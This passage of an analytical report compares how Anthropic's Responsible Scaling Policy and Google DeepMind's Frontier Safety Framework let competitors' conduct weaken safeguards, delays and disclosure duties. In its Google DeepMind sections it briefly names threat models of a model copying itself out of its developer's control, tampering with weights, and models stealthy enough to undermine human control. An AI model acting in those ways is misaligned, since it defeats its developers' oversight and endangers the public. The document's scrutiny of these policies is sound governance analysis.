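The clause nevertheless applied more widely after March 2025, because a rival could now trigger it at any of four thresholds instead of two. Version 2.0 had one threshold for weapons and one for AI research. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a second weapons threshold, for models that substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It also split the AI research threshold into two: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards for the new weapons threshold but had not yet described them, so there was no definite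 standard for judging whether a rival's protections were equivalent.

In version 2.2, Anthropic instead changed the safeguards by narrowing the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version also excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. This slightly reduced both the security Anthropic had to provide and the security a rival would need to count as equivalent.

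The insider change shows that the competitor clause gave Anthropic little new power. The company eased a safeguard by ordinary amendment, without mentioning a rival, and its board could have approved much larger changes the same way. Footnote 18 is better understood as a warning about one reason Anthropic might amend the policy, and a promise to do two things if it acted for that reason.

### What Anthropic told readers, and how they responded

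Anthropic didn't mention the new clause in its changelog for version 2.0. The changelog, reprinted in full in version 2.1, has eleven entries on what Anthropic calls the most notable changes, such as new thresholds, less frequent testing and looser rules for trusted users. The most relevant entry is on accountability. It covers "a number of changes" to the procedural commitments, which had included the emergency clause, but none of its examples concerns other developers.

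The omission from the changelog is significant. Footnote 18 is attached to a paragraph in which Anthropic promises to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog, yet a reader who relied on the changelog would not have learned that a rival's carelessness could now justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic could answer that it only claimed to list the most notable changes, and that anyone could read the footnote.

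The clause is also missing from the summary at the front of the policy. That summary and *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) both present the revision as more flexible while restating Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic published some reasons for wanting flexibility. It listed four ways it had fallen short of the old policy in the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. All four concerned its tests, so they don't explain why it rewrote the passage about rivals.

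Stein-Perlman (2024), an outside reader, compared the old and new policies in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* on the day version 2.0 came out and quoted the footnote among the changes.

In 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article in Obsolete, criticized a different change. It pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but was now treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic had recorded the end of that commitment in its changelog for version 2.1, which it had not done for the competitor clause. That clause also mattered more in practice once Anthropic had an ASL-3 model, because the company now had stronger safeguards that it could lower.

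*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending Anthropic's 2026 replacement of the policy, concedes that the old policy was easy to see as a way for the company to bind itself, but argues that Anthropic had "always" included language warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. This is a fair description of versions 2.0 to 2.2, but a stretch for version 1.0, because in 2023 Anthropic described an emergency involving a clearly bad actor and rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could excuse its own. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of the footnote, and Anthropic instead adopted what it calls "competitor-contingent commitments".

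## What does Anthropic's policy make depend on rivals since 2026?

Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay a dangerous model only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if every competitor with a similar model has strong safeguards. The promise covers only models powerful enough to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Otherwise, Anthropic decides for itself whether to go ahead and explains its reasoning in public reports.

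### From a promise with an exception to a plan with conditions

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed it to lower those safeguards if a rival was careless. Version 3.0 (2026) drops that general commitment. It lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to put in place whatever others do, and separately lists "industry-wide recommendations" that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

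Anthropic says in version 3.0 that its previous policy committed it to safeguards "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. That description overlooks the footnote. Williams and Freund write that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and didn't correct people who read it that way.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. Its tests could no longer show that its models posed little biological risk, but they couldn't show that the risk was high either, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. And a single company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for more advanced models. Anthropic wrote in the policy that a situation in which a careless rival forces it to weaken its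 safeguards "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

To show how hard the later safeguards would be, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5, the highest level on RAND's security scale, is "currently not possible". This example doesn't fully support the new design, because if nobody can reach level 5, Anthropic has a reason not to promise it whatever rivals do. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry call for roughly level 4.

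### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic sets out its own plans and its recommendations side by side for four capability thresholds.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
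| Help expert-backed teams make novel weapons | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | Make a similar argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models won't do this |
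| Automate or greatly accelerate research in key fields | Research new security methods, log and analyse all critical development work, and test the models' alignment | Make a strong argument that covers leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. Its commitments fall much further short of its recommendations on novel weapons. There, it recommends defences that even well-funded groups couldn't reliably get around, but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it designed mainly to stop attackers with modest resources.

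Anthropic's firmest unconditional promise is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. These include filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers (AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), controls on which trusted users are exempt from the filters, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security measures. Anthropic may change the details but promises "equally or more robust measures over time".

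A footnote qualifies even this promise by describing the column of company plans as an overview of commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. Under the closest passage elsewhere in the policy, which is weaker, Anthropic will either keep to the safeguards it has described or report the changes, and should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet its unilateral commitments.

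Anthropic must also publish two new kinds of document, whatever its rivals do. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's public models and from some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

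### Which models count as "highly capable"

Appendix A sets out the commitments that depend on rivals in three rows. Two of the rows can oblige Anthropic to delay, but they apply only to "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic gave energy, robotics, weapons and AI as examples, but for now it tests only for AI research. A model qualified if it could make two years of AI progress, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace, happen in one year.

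Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with two alternative tests. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if overall AI capabilities are advancing, or it expects them to advance, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

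Making every researcher twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' gains in one year, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raised the threshold again by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold, but AI tools brought it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains one after another. Anthropic could therefore have treated the threshold as crossed under version 3.1, but it would not under version 3.4, because progress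 is no faster than before.

Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. That aim is coherent, and a steady overall pace is arguably weak evidence of such self-improvement. But the change may also make Anthropic's duties to delay begin later.

### The three rows of Appendix A

The row headed "Anthropic in the lead" applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations, and will delay development and deployment as needed to do so.

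Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when there is clear evidence, and it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Delaying also shrinks the lead. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead, needs a year to make its model safe, and considers a lead of less than three months insignificant. If its rivals keep advancing, it would have to wait six months and could then go ahead with half the safety work unfinished.

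The next row, "Competitors have strong safety measures", can apply when the race is close. For it to apply, Anthropic must have "strong evidence" that all competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does.

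The word "all" makes this condition hard to meet. If five competitors are close to such a model, just one that is careless, or too secretive for Anthropic to assess, is enough to release Anthropic from the duty. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the high standard of evidence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that rivals' models and safeguards are so hard to assess that a promise to pause whenever Anthropic lacked evidence about them could require a large sacrifice that nobody believed was worthwhile.

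The final row, "General upleveling", has the condition that is easiest to meet. It requires strong evidence that just one competitor has a significantly better safeguard than Anthropic's equivalent, and that Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. The row isn't limited to highly capable models. When the condition is met, Anthropic must make a "significant effort" to match the safeguard, but it "will not necessarily delay" a model in the meantime.

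Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It might accept a delay on incomplete evidence, or it might decide that the evidence never became clear enough to justify one.

Karnofsky thinks the benefits and drawbacks of these commitments are both "pretty low". He describes them as a way to signal intentions, not a robust solution to the problem of coordination. But he thinks they could put real pressure on all the leading companies not to cut corners if every one of them showed convincingly that it had prevented its models from acting against human interests, and offered to share sensitive evidence privately.

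### The situation that no row covers

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals, A and B, are each about to finish a highly capable model. A has excellent safeguards and B has almost none. Anthropic isn't in the lead, so the duty that comes with a lead doesn't apply. Not all of its competitors have strong safeguards, so it also doesn't have to delay until its own safeguards match theirs. It may have to try to adopt some of A's cheaper safeguards, but it can release its model before it has adopted them.

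This is the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy, and may well be the most likely one in a close race. It is also very dangerous, because several companies would have extremely powerful models and at least one would protect its model badly. Anthropic's justification is that delaying would let B set the pace. But Appendix A would free Anthropic from any duty to delay even if B were a small company with few users and A were setting the pace.

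A model might help expert teams create a novel biological weapon without being able to automate AI research. It would not be "highly capable", so Appendix A wouldn't require a delay even if Anthropic were the only company with such a model. Anthropic would still have to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but not the stronger ones it recommends for the industry.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added two sentences above the rows to address the uncovered cases. It wrote that the commitments don't prevent it from holding back a model in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no row applies. In its public log of updates, Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had been just as free to pause under version 3.0. The sentences make Anthropic's intentions clearer but create no duty, and any company is free to delay its own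 product unless a contract forbids it.

### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model on the grounds of marginal risk, and it no longer needs an exception to do so. Its policy instead requires further explanation and a higher level of approval when it makes this argument.

The duty to explain applies if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and if it justifies going ahead "based partly on" marginal risk. Its Risk Report must then cover four more topics:

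- what Anthropic knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the technology further
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and to encourage regulation

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Under version 2, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust.

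Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it believes certain models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the total risk. In the example of companies A and B, company A would have to discuss the 11 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack as well as the 1 in 1,000 that its own release added.

The procedure leaves Anthropic some discretion. It doesn't define a "major role" or specify who decides whether marginal risk has played one, and the marginal-risk argument could be one of several in a report. The approval also applies to the Risk Report, not to each model release. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of how the model changes the risks, but the procedure doesn't explicitly require the board and the Trust to approve that analysis.

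Outsiders may not see the whole argument either. Anthropic can redact a report to protect trade secrets, confidential contracts or public safety, and information about competitors could easily fall under one of these. In version 3.0, it promised a full outside review only if a report covered highly capable models and the redactions prevented readers from properly judging its conclusions. Karnofsky thinks this threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, and says a shortage of time is part of the reason it isn't. He adds that suitable reviewers are hard to find, because they need both expertise and no close ties to Anthropic's staff.

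### Changes from version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing the three rows of Appendix A. The revisions mainly changed the thresholds and the checks on its Risk Reports.

Version 3.1 redefined "highly capable", added the sentences on pausing, and slightly loosened the internal review. In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" were to comment on each report. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback, without specifying that it must come from separate reviewers.

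In version 3.2, from 29 April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. These powers could matter a lot if Anthropic ever relied on marginal risk, because the Trust could ask for independent advice before deciding whether to approve the report.

In version 3.3, from 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing cause damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now the model must be more capable, able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists (perhaps a few hundred people), so that a well-funded team could design and deploy the weapon without recruiting one. But the potential damage need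 only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic judges whether a team would need such a specialist as if the best AI models of 2023 were still the best available, so this baseline is fixed, like those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Version 3.4, from 8 July, appears to be the latest. It raised the threshold for automated research and reduced the number of employees entitled to see the full Risk Report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted text. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version, because it wants to restrict some highly sensitive information as the company grows. However, Anthropic must now disclose that each redaction in the public version exists, and aims to briefly explain why it was made.

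### How the press described the change

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires it to delay only if one of two rows in Appendix A applies. Otherwise, Anthropic may continue even if no rival has released a similar model. Even after a rival's release, if that rival and all the others with highly capable models have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them and delay until it does. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model "if a competitor has already released a similar system", but version 3.0 contains no such rule.

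Later in the article, City AM reported more accurately that pauses would no longer apply if Anthropic believed it had no lead. That description covers how the duty in the first row ends, but omits the evidence needed for it to begin, the separate duty to match careful competitors, and the restriction to highly capable models.

The news site Futurism reported that Anthropic had dropped its core 2023 promise to stop training and refuse to deploy a system without proper safeguards. The report is broadly right about the main commitment, but the old policy also had an exception. Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Taken literally, this goes further than the policy, in which Anthropic still promises to delay development in two scenarios.

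### Is it better to admit the limits?

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first but came to view it more positively. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate its marginal risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and added new measures such as Risk Reports. They prefer the last option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

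Williams and Freund are still concerned that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's word, that other companies may weaken their own policies without adding any transparency, and that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. They also argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. A reader who replied to Karnofsky's post made a similar but sharper complaint, quoting a comment whose writer was less troubled by the broken commitments than by Karnofsky's apparent unwillingness to take responsibility for regulation.

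The most serious objection to the case for honesty is that a promise can be useful even if the company might break it. To avoid pausing under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to break it openly or invoke a clause that required it to admit serious danger. Williams and Freund accept much of this. They write that the commitment made deploying an inadequately protected model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that the reaction won't be the same if Anthropic admits unacceptable risk in a Risk Report while justifying deployment. The claim that Anthropic would never have paused is also a prediction about its own behaviour, and dropping the promise made it more likely to come true.

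As a fourth option, Anthropic could have kept the old promise, published the new reports alongside it, and set out in advance what it would do if it ever used the exception. Karnofsky considers a version of this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and admits that it wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He rejects it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from. He also expects that few people would have been alarmed if Anthropic had used the exception, and that other developers would have learned they could abandon such promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

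Karnofsky's best argument is about how the old promise affected judgements inside the company. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to pause for years, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure. Strict promises do have this drawback, and weaker consequences should make candid reports easier. But the new policy doesn't remove the problem, because Anthropic still decides whether its own model is highly capable and could still have to delay if it decides that it is.

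Much of the disagreement depends on why the old policy worked when it did. Karnofsky believes that it led Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse for weapons than they would otherwise have been, mainly because everyone at the company knew leadership had publicly committed to the goal. If he is right, the Roadmap could have a similar effect without any threat of a pause. But if staff worked so hard because the company might otherwise have had to stop releasing models, Anthropic has given up much of what made the policy effective. Karnofsky is relatively optimistic, but calls it "very much an open question".

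## What does Google DeepMind make depend on other developers?

Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has allowed itself to consider other companies' models when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release and how well it must guard the model's weights. In February 2025, it had warned more broadly and vaguely that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others adopted similar ones. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, contains neither this warning nor the later provision. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), an article on a trade news site for advertisers.

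### The first version, May 2024

Google DeepMind's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind set these thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It also defined five levels of security to prevent theft of the weights and four levels of deployment safeguards to prevent misuse of a released model. But it didn't say which levels each threshold required, so there were few definite requirements that a rival's behaviour could loosen.

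Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on other developers only indirectly. Deployment level 1 called for the "prevailing industry safeguards" against a given danger, where appropriate, so the standard would have been weak if the industry's usual filters were weak. Level 2 depended less on other developers, because Google DeepMind would set a target for how well the safeguards had to hold up and deploy the model only after testers had shown that the safeguards met it.

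### The warning of February 2025

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each misuse threshold. It chose level 2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI progress, and level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research.

It also added, on its opening page, that Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The same page describes certain safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively".

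The warning is broader than the argument for it. Google DeepMind argued that "certain mitigations" lose much of their value if other developers don't apply them, but the warning covers all the protocols in the framework, including tests of the company's own models. Taken literally, the warning would have allowed the company to stop testing for dangerous abilities because its rivals didn't test. That would make little sense, since a company learns something useful from testing its own model whatever others do.

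Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, describes security as a "collective-action problem" and urges developers to work towards common standards, but doesn't repeat the warning about adoption. It also reports that Google DeepMind had already applied the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0, so the warning seems to have been about what the company might do later.

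It is hard to tell what would have brought the warning into effect, because Google DeepMind didn't specify which organisations were relevant, how many of them had to adopt similar protocols, or how long it would wait. It also didn't promise to check what those organisations were doing or to announce that it had dropped a protocol for this reason.

A separate passage allowed the company to adjust its recommended security levels as it learned more about the risks. It gave the example of a model no more capable than "widely available models that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This argument is mostly about evidence, because if the public has used an equally capable model for some time without disaster, the capability may be less dangerous than Google DeepMind had thought. But a short record is weak evidence about rare events. If a model created a 1 in 100 chance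 of a catastrophic attack each year, there would still be a 99% chance of no such attack in the first year.

Version 2.0 also weakened the 2024 promise to pause or add further checks if safeguards weren't ready, because its response plans only "may" involve a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a pause, although both still require an internal review before external deployment of a model that has crossed a threshold.

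### Why one company's security may achieve little

Suppose four companies, including Google, have equally capable models, and a thief needs only one. Suppose also that in a given year, Google has a 10% chance of having its model's weights stolen, and each of the other three has a 20% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen that year is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8³), or about 54%.

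Google then spends heavily on security and cuts its own chance to 1%. The overall chance falls only to about 49%, and might fall by less in practice, because thieves who give up on Google could concentrate on the others. If all four companies get down to 1%, the overall chance is about 4%. If one of them publishes its weights, attackers can simply download them, and Google's security no longer affects whether they can get such a model.

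Google DeepMind wants the whole field to act because one company's security helps more when the others are careful too. Using the same numbers, Google's improvement from 10% to 1% cuts the overall chance from about 13% to 4% if the other three companies are already at 1%.

The argument matters most for level 4 security, which Google DeepMind says the whole field must adopt. It warns that security this strong may hinder innovation. Accepting that drawback makes less sense if a thief can steal an equally capable model from a company that hasn't adopted level 4.

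The argument fails when Google's model is clearly ahead of all others. A thief then has no comparable model to steal instead, so cutting Google's chance of a theft from 10% to 1% reduces the overall chance by nine percentage points. Even if rivals are only six months behind, good security gives defenders that time to prepare, for example by repairing software that the model could help attack.

It is also weaker when a rival's model is easy to steal but nobody has stolen it. Its developer can still monitor users, improve the filters or withdraw the model, but could do none of this with a stolen copy. Lower security at Google would give thieves another chance to obtain such a model, and might let a different group get one.

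Security also has purposes that don't depend on what thieves can get from other developers. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says its measures should prevent unauthorised changes to the weights and reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's control. Tampering with Gemini could harm Google's users even if other developers were careless, and a rival's poor security wouldn't make an escaped Google model any safer.

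Finally, a company that waits for others gives them a reason to wait as well, and common rules would help with this. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body for the most advanced models, whatever country they come from and whether or not their weights are open. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the reviews could later become mandatory. They could also give Google DeepMind better evidence about its rivals' models than it can gather alone.

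### What replaced the warning in September 2025

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added comparisons with other developers' models to the criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It also removed the warning about adoption and stopped calling the safeguards recommendations for the industry collectively. On their own, these two removals look like a firmer commitment. The company kept the argument that the safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

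| | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the protocols | No condition | "May depend on" others | No condition | No condition |
| Security of the weights | No comparison with other models | Level may change if widely available models are as capable and haven't demonstrably caused severe harm | Level may change if equally capable public models have weaker security; matching similar models may be enough | As in 3.0, and matching may also be enough at lower thresholds |
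| Safeguards against misuse | "Prevailing industry safeguards" at one level | No explicit comparison | Other public models' abilities and safeguards count | As in 3.0, and also at a lower weapons threshold |
| Deployment safeguards for models that speed up AI research | As for misuse | As for misuse | No comparison | No comparison |

When Google DeepMind judges whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough for release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Version 3.0 added this comparison for misuse.

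Suppose a new Gemini model crosses the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and testers get past its filters in 3% of attempts. A rival's public model has crossed the same threshold, and its filters fail in 30% of attempts. Google DeepMind could argue that most attackers would use the rival's model anyway, so releasing Gemini would add little danger.

This is reasonable if the two models are equally useful to an attacker. But a threshold is only a minimum, and two models above it can differ a lot in how useful they are. The example in the company's longer explanation requires only that the other model be at the same threshold and have less effective safeguards. If Gemini were much better at helping attackers, the rival's model would be a poor substitute for it.

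The risk that Gemini adds would also rise if the rival later improved its filters. Google DeepMind says it "may" update its assessments and safeguards based on what it learns after release, but it doesn't promise to strengthen its safeguards when a rival does.

Before September 2025, the framework had no explicit comparison of this kind for misuse safeguards. The standard for safety cases was also loosened that month. Version 2.0 required a safety case to show that the company had "minimised" severe risks to an appropriate level, while version 3.0 requires it to show only that the company has "reduced" them to an appropriate level. The company may now cite other developers' models as part of that argument.

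The comparison doesn't extend to deployment safeguards for models that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that part of the danger comes from these models possibly acting against human interests inside the company that built them, and a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce that danger.

### Matching other developers' security

Version 3.0 also changed when Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels. Version 2.0 gave the example of equally capable models being widely available without having demonstrably caused severe harm, which would suggest that the capability may be fairly safe. Version 3.0 requires only that such models are publicly available and "have weaker security applied". The reason is now marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. A public model that had already helped cause a disaster could therefore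 meet the new condition, though it wouldn't have fit the earlier example.

Google DeepMind may also accept a security level below its own recommendation if it judges the protection adequate on other grounds. For example, it may judge security adequate if it would "match or exceed" what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. This comparison isn't limited to public models, as the one for misuse is, and the company doesn't say whether it would match the best-protected model, a typical one or the least protected.

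If the recommended level is 3 and every developer with a similar model is at level 2, Google DeepMind could judge level 2 adequate. Another company with the same rule could then cite Google DeepMind and stay at level 2. Each would be matching the others, and none would have a reason under the rule to reach level 3, which Google DeepMind considers the minimum for the field.

The same passage covers models that can automate AI research. Google DeepMind warns that unrestricted access to such models could be catastrophic without an effective defence. It could still decide that level 3 security was enough for its own model if a competitor with a similar model had only level 3. It has little reason to pay for level 4 if thieves can easily get the competitor's model. But if the competitor's weights are still secure, or Google's model is better, accepting level 3 creates a serious new risk.

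Google DeepMind can also accept lower security without citing a rival if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

### Version 3.1 and the missing trigger

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised its recommended security level for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks from 2 to 2+. The additions are meant to stop insiders and well-resourced groups that aren't states. They may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and tests that imitate skilled attackers. Google DeepMind didn't make the change conditional on other companies, which suggests that it doesn't treat the collective-action problem as a reason to put off security improvements it can manage.

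Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One is for weapons, and the other is for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that they might undermine human control. A model's security at either level may be acceptable if it matches that of other developers' similar models. For the weapons level, Google DeepMind may also consider other companies' misuse safeguards.

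Google DeepMind makes these comparisons as part of its ordinary assessment of a model that has crossed a threshold, and no particular event triggers them. The assessment also covers the effectiveness of the model's safeguards, the scale of the release and any record of misuse. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much weight each factor should get. It could approve a release partly because a rival's filters are weak, without deciding to lower a requirement.

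Google DeepMind does not have to confirm its view of a rival to any stated standard. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it would usually rely on what the rival had disclosed about its own security. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

An internal body must approve the remaining risk before a model that has reached a threshold goes to outside users. For some small, low-risk releases, it may do so without a full assessment of the model's capabilities. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three councils that might approve its plans for models nearing a threshold. Since version 3.0, it has referred only to the "appropriate governance function". It added a three-sentence section on governance in version 3.1, but the section doesn't name the body.

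Google DeepMind doesn't promise to tell the public when a rival's model has influenced a decision. It aims to share information with governments if a model at a critical threshold poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". But if the company had already concluded that the model added little risk, it might decide that the model didn't fit this description.

Google DeepMind doesn't set a limit on overall risk either. It considers misuse safeguards adequate if they reduce "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the proposed release to an acceptable level, so any danger that other developers' models have already created doesn't count against the release.

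The announcement of version 3.0, by Flynn and colleagues, says the new process includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". It doesn't mention that other companies' models can affect those determinations, or that the warning about adoption was removed. The change log in version 3.1 lists only that version's changes, so a reader would have to compare the documents to notice.

The comparisons may now matter in practice. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report released in October, assesses the new model against both the critical and the tracked thresholds. In a review of the model's safety documents, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Google couldn't rule out, in its summary, that the model had reached various thresholds. He welcomes the report's length, 217 pages, but complains that he often couldn't tell what its scores meant.

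Google also reports that AI has not significantly accelerated its research end to end, though AI has automated some parts. This suggests that its recommendations for level 3 and level 4 security don't yet apply. The misuse comparisons could apply sooner, but it is unconfirmed whether Google counted another company's model in Argon's favour.

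## How do the triggers, checks and disclosure duties compare?

OpenAI sets the strictest conditions for weakening safeguards in response to a rival. It must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind sets hardly any conditions, because it treats other companies' models as one factor in an ordinary safety review. Anthropic no longer has a clause that permits weaker safeguards, but its most demanding duties apply only if it has good evidence about its competitors.

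| Framework | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who decides | What the company must publish, and when | How far safeguards may fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | "Rigorously confirm" | Not specified; normally the chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The adjustment, and information showing that it is still more protective than the rival; no deadline | To just above the rival's level, if overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise |
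| Anthropic, 1.0 | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | None stated, but it must present a "compelling case" | Presumably the board, after consulting the Trust; Anthropic also consults governments | The case for loosening, as far as possible; no deadline | No limit stated |
| Anthropic, 2.0 to 2.2 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and creates a serious risk | None stated | The board, after consulting the Trust | The overall level of risk from AI, with no deadline; any new version of the policy, before it takes effect | No limit stated |
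| Anthropic, 3.4: duties to delay | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close competitors have strong safeguards | "Clear" or "strong" evidence, needed for a duty to begin | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nothing specific to these duties | To the level Anthropic plans to maintain whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic, 3.4: marginal-risk argument | Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead | None stated | The same two; also the board and the Trust if the argument plays a "major role" | A comparison with competitors and three related topics, in a Risk Report every three to six months | No separate limit; Anthropic's own plans still apply |
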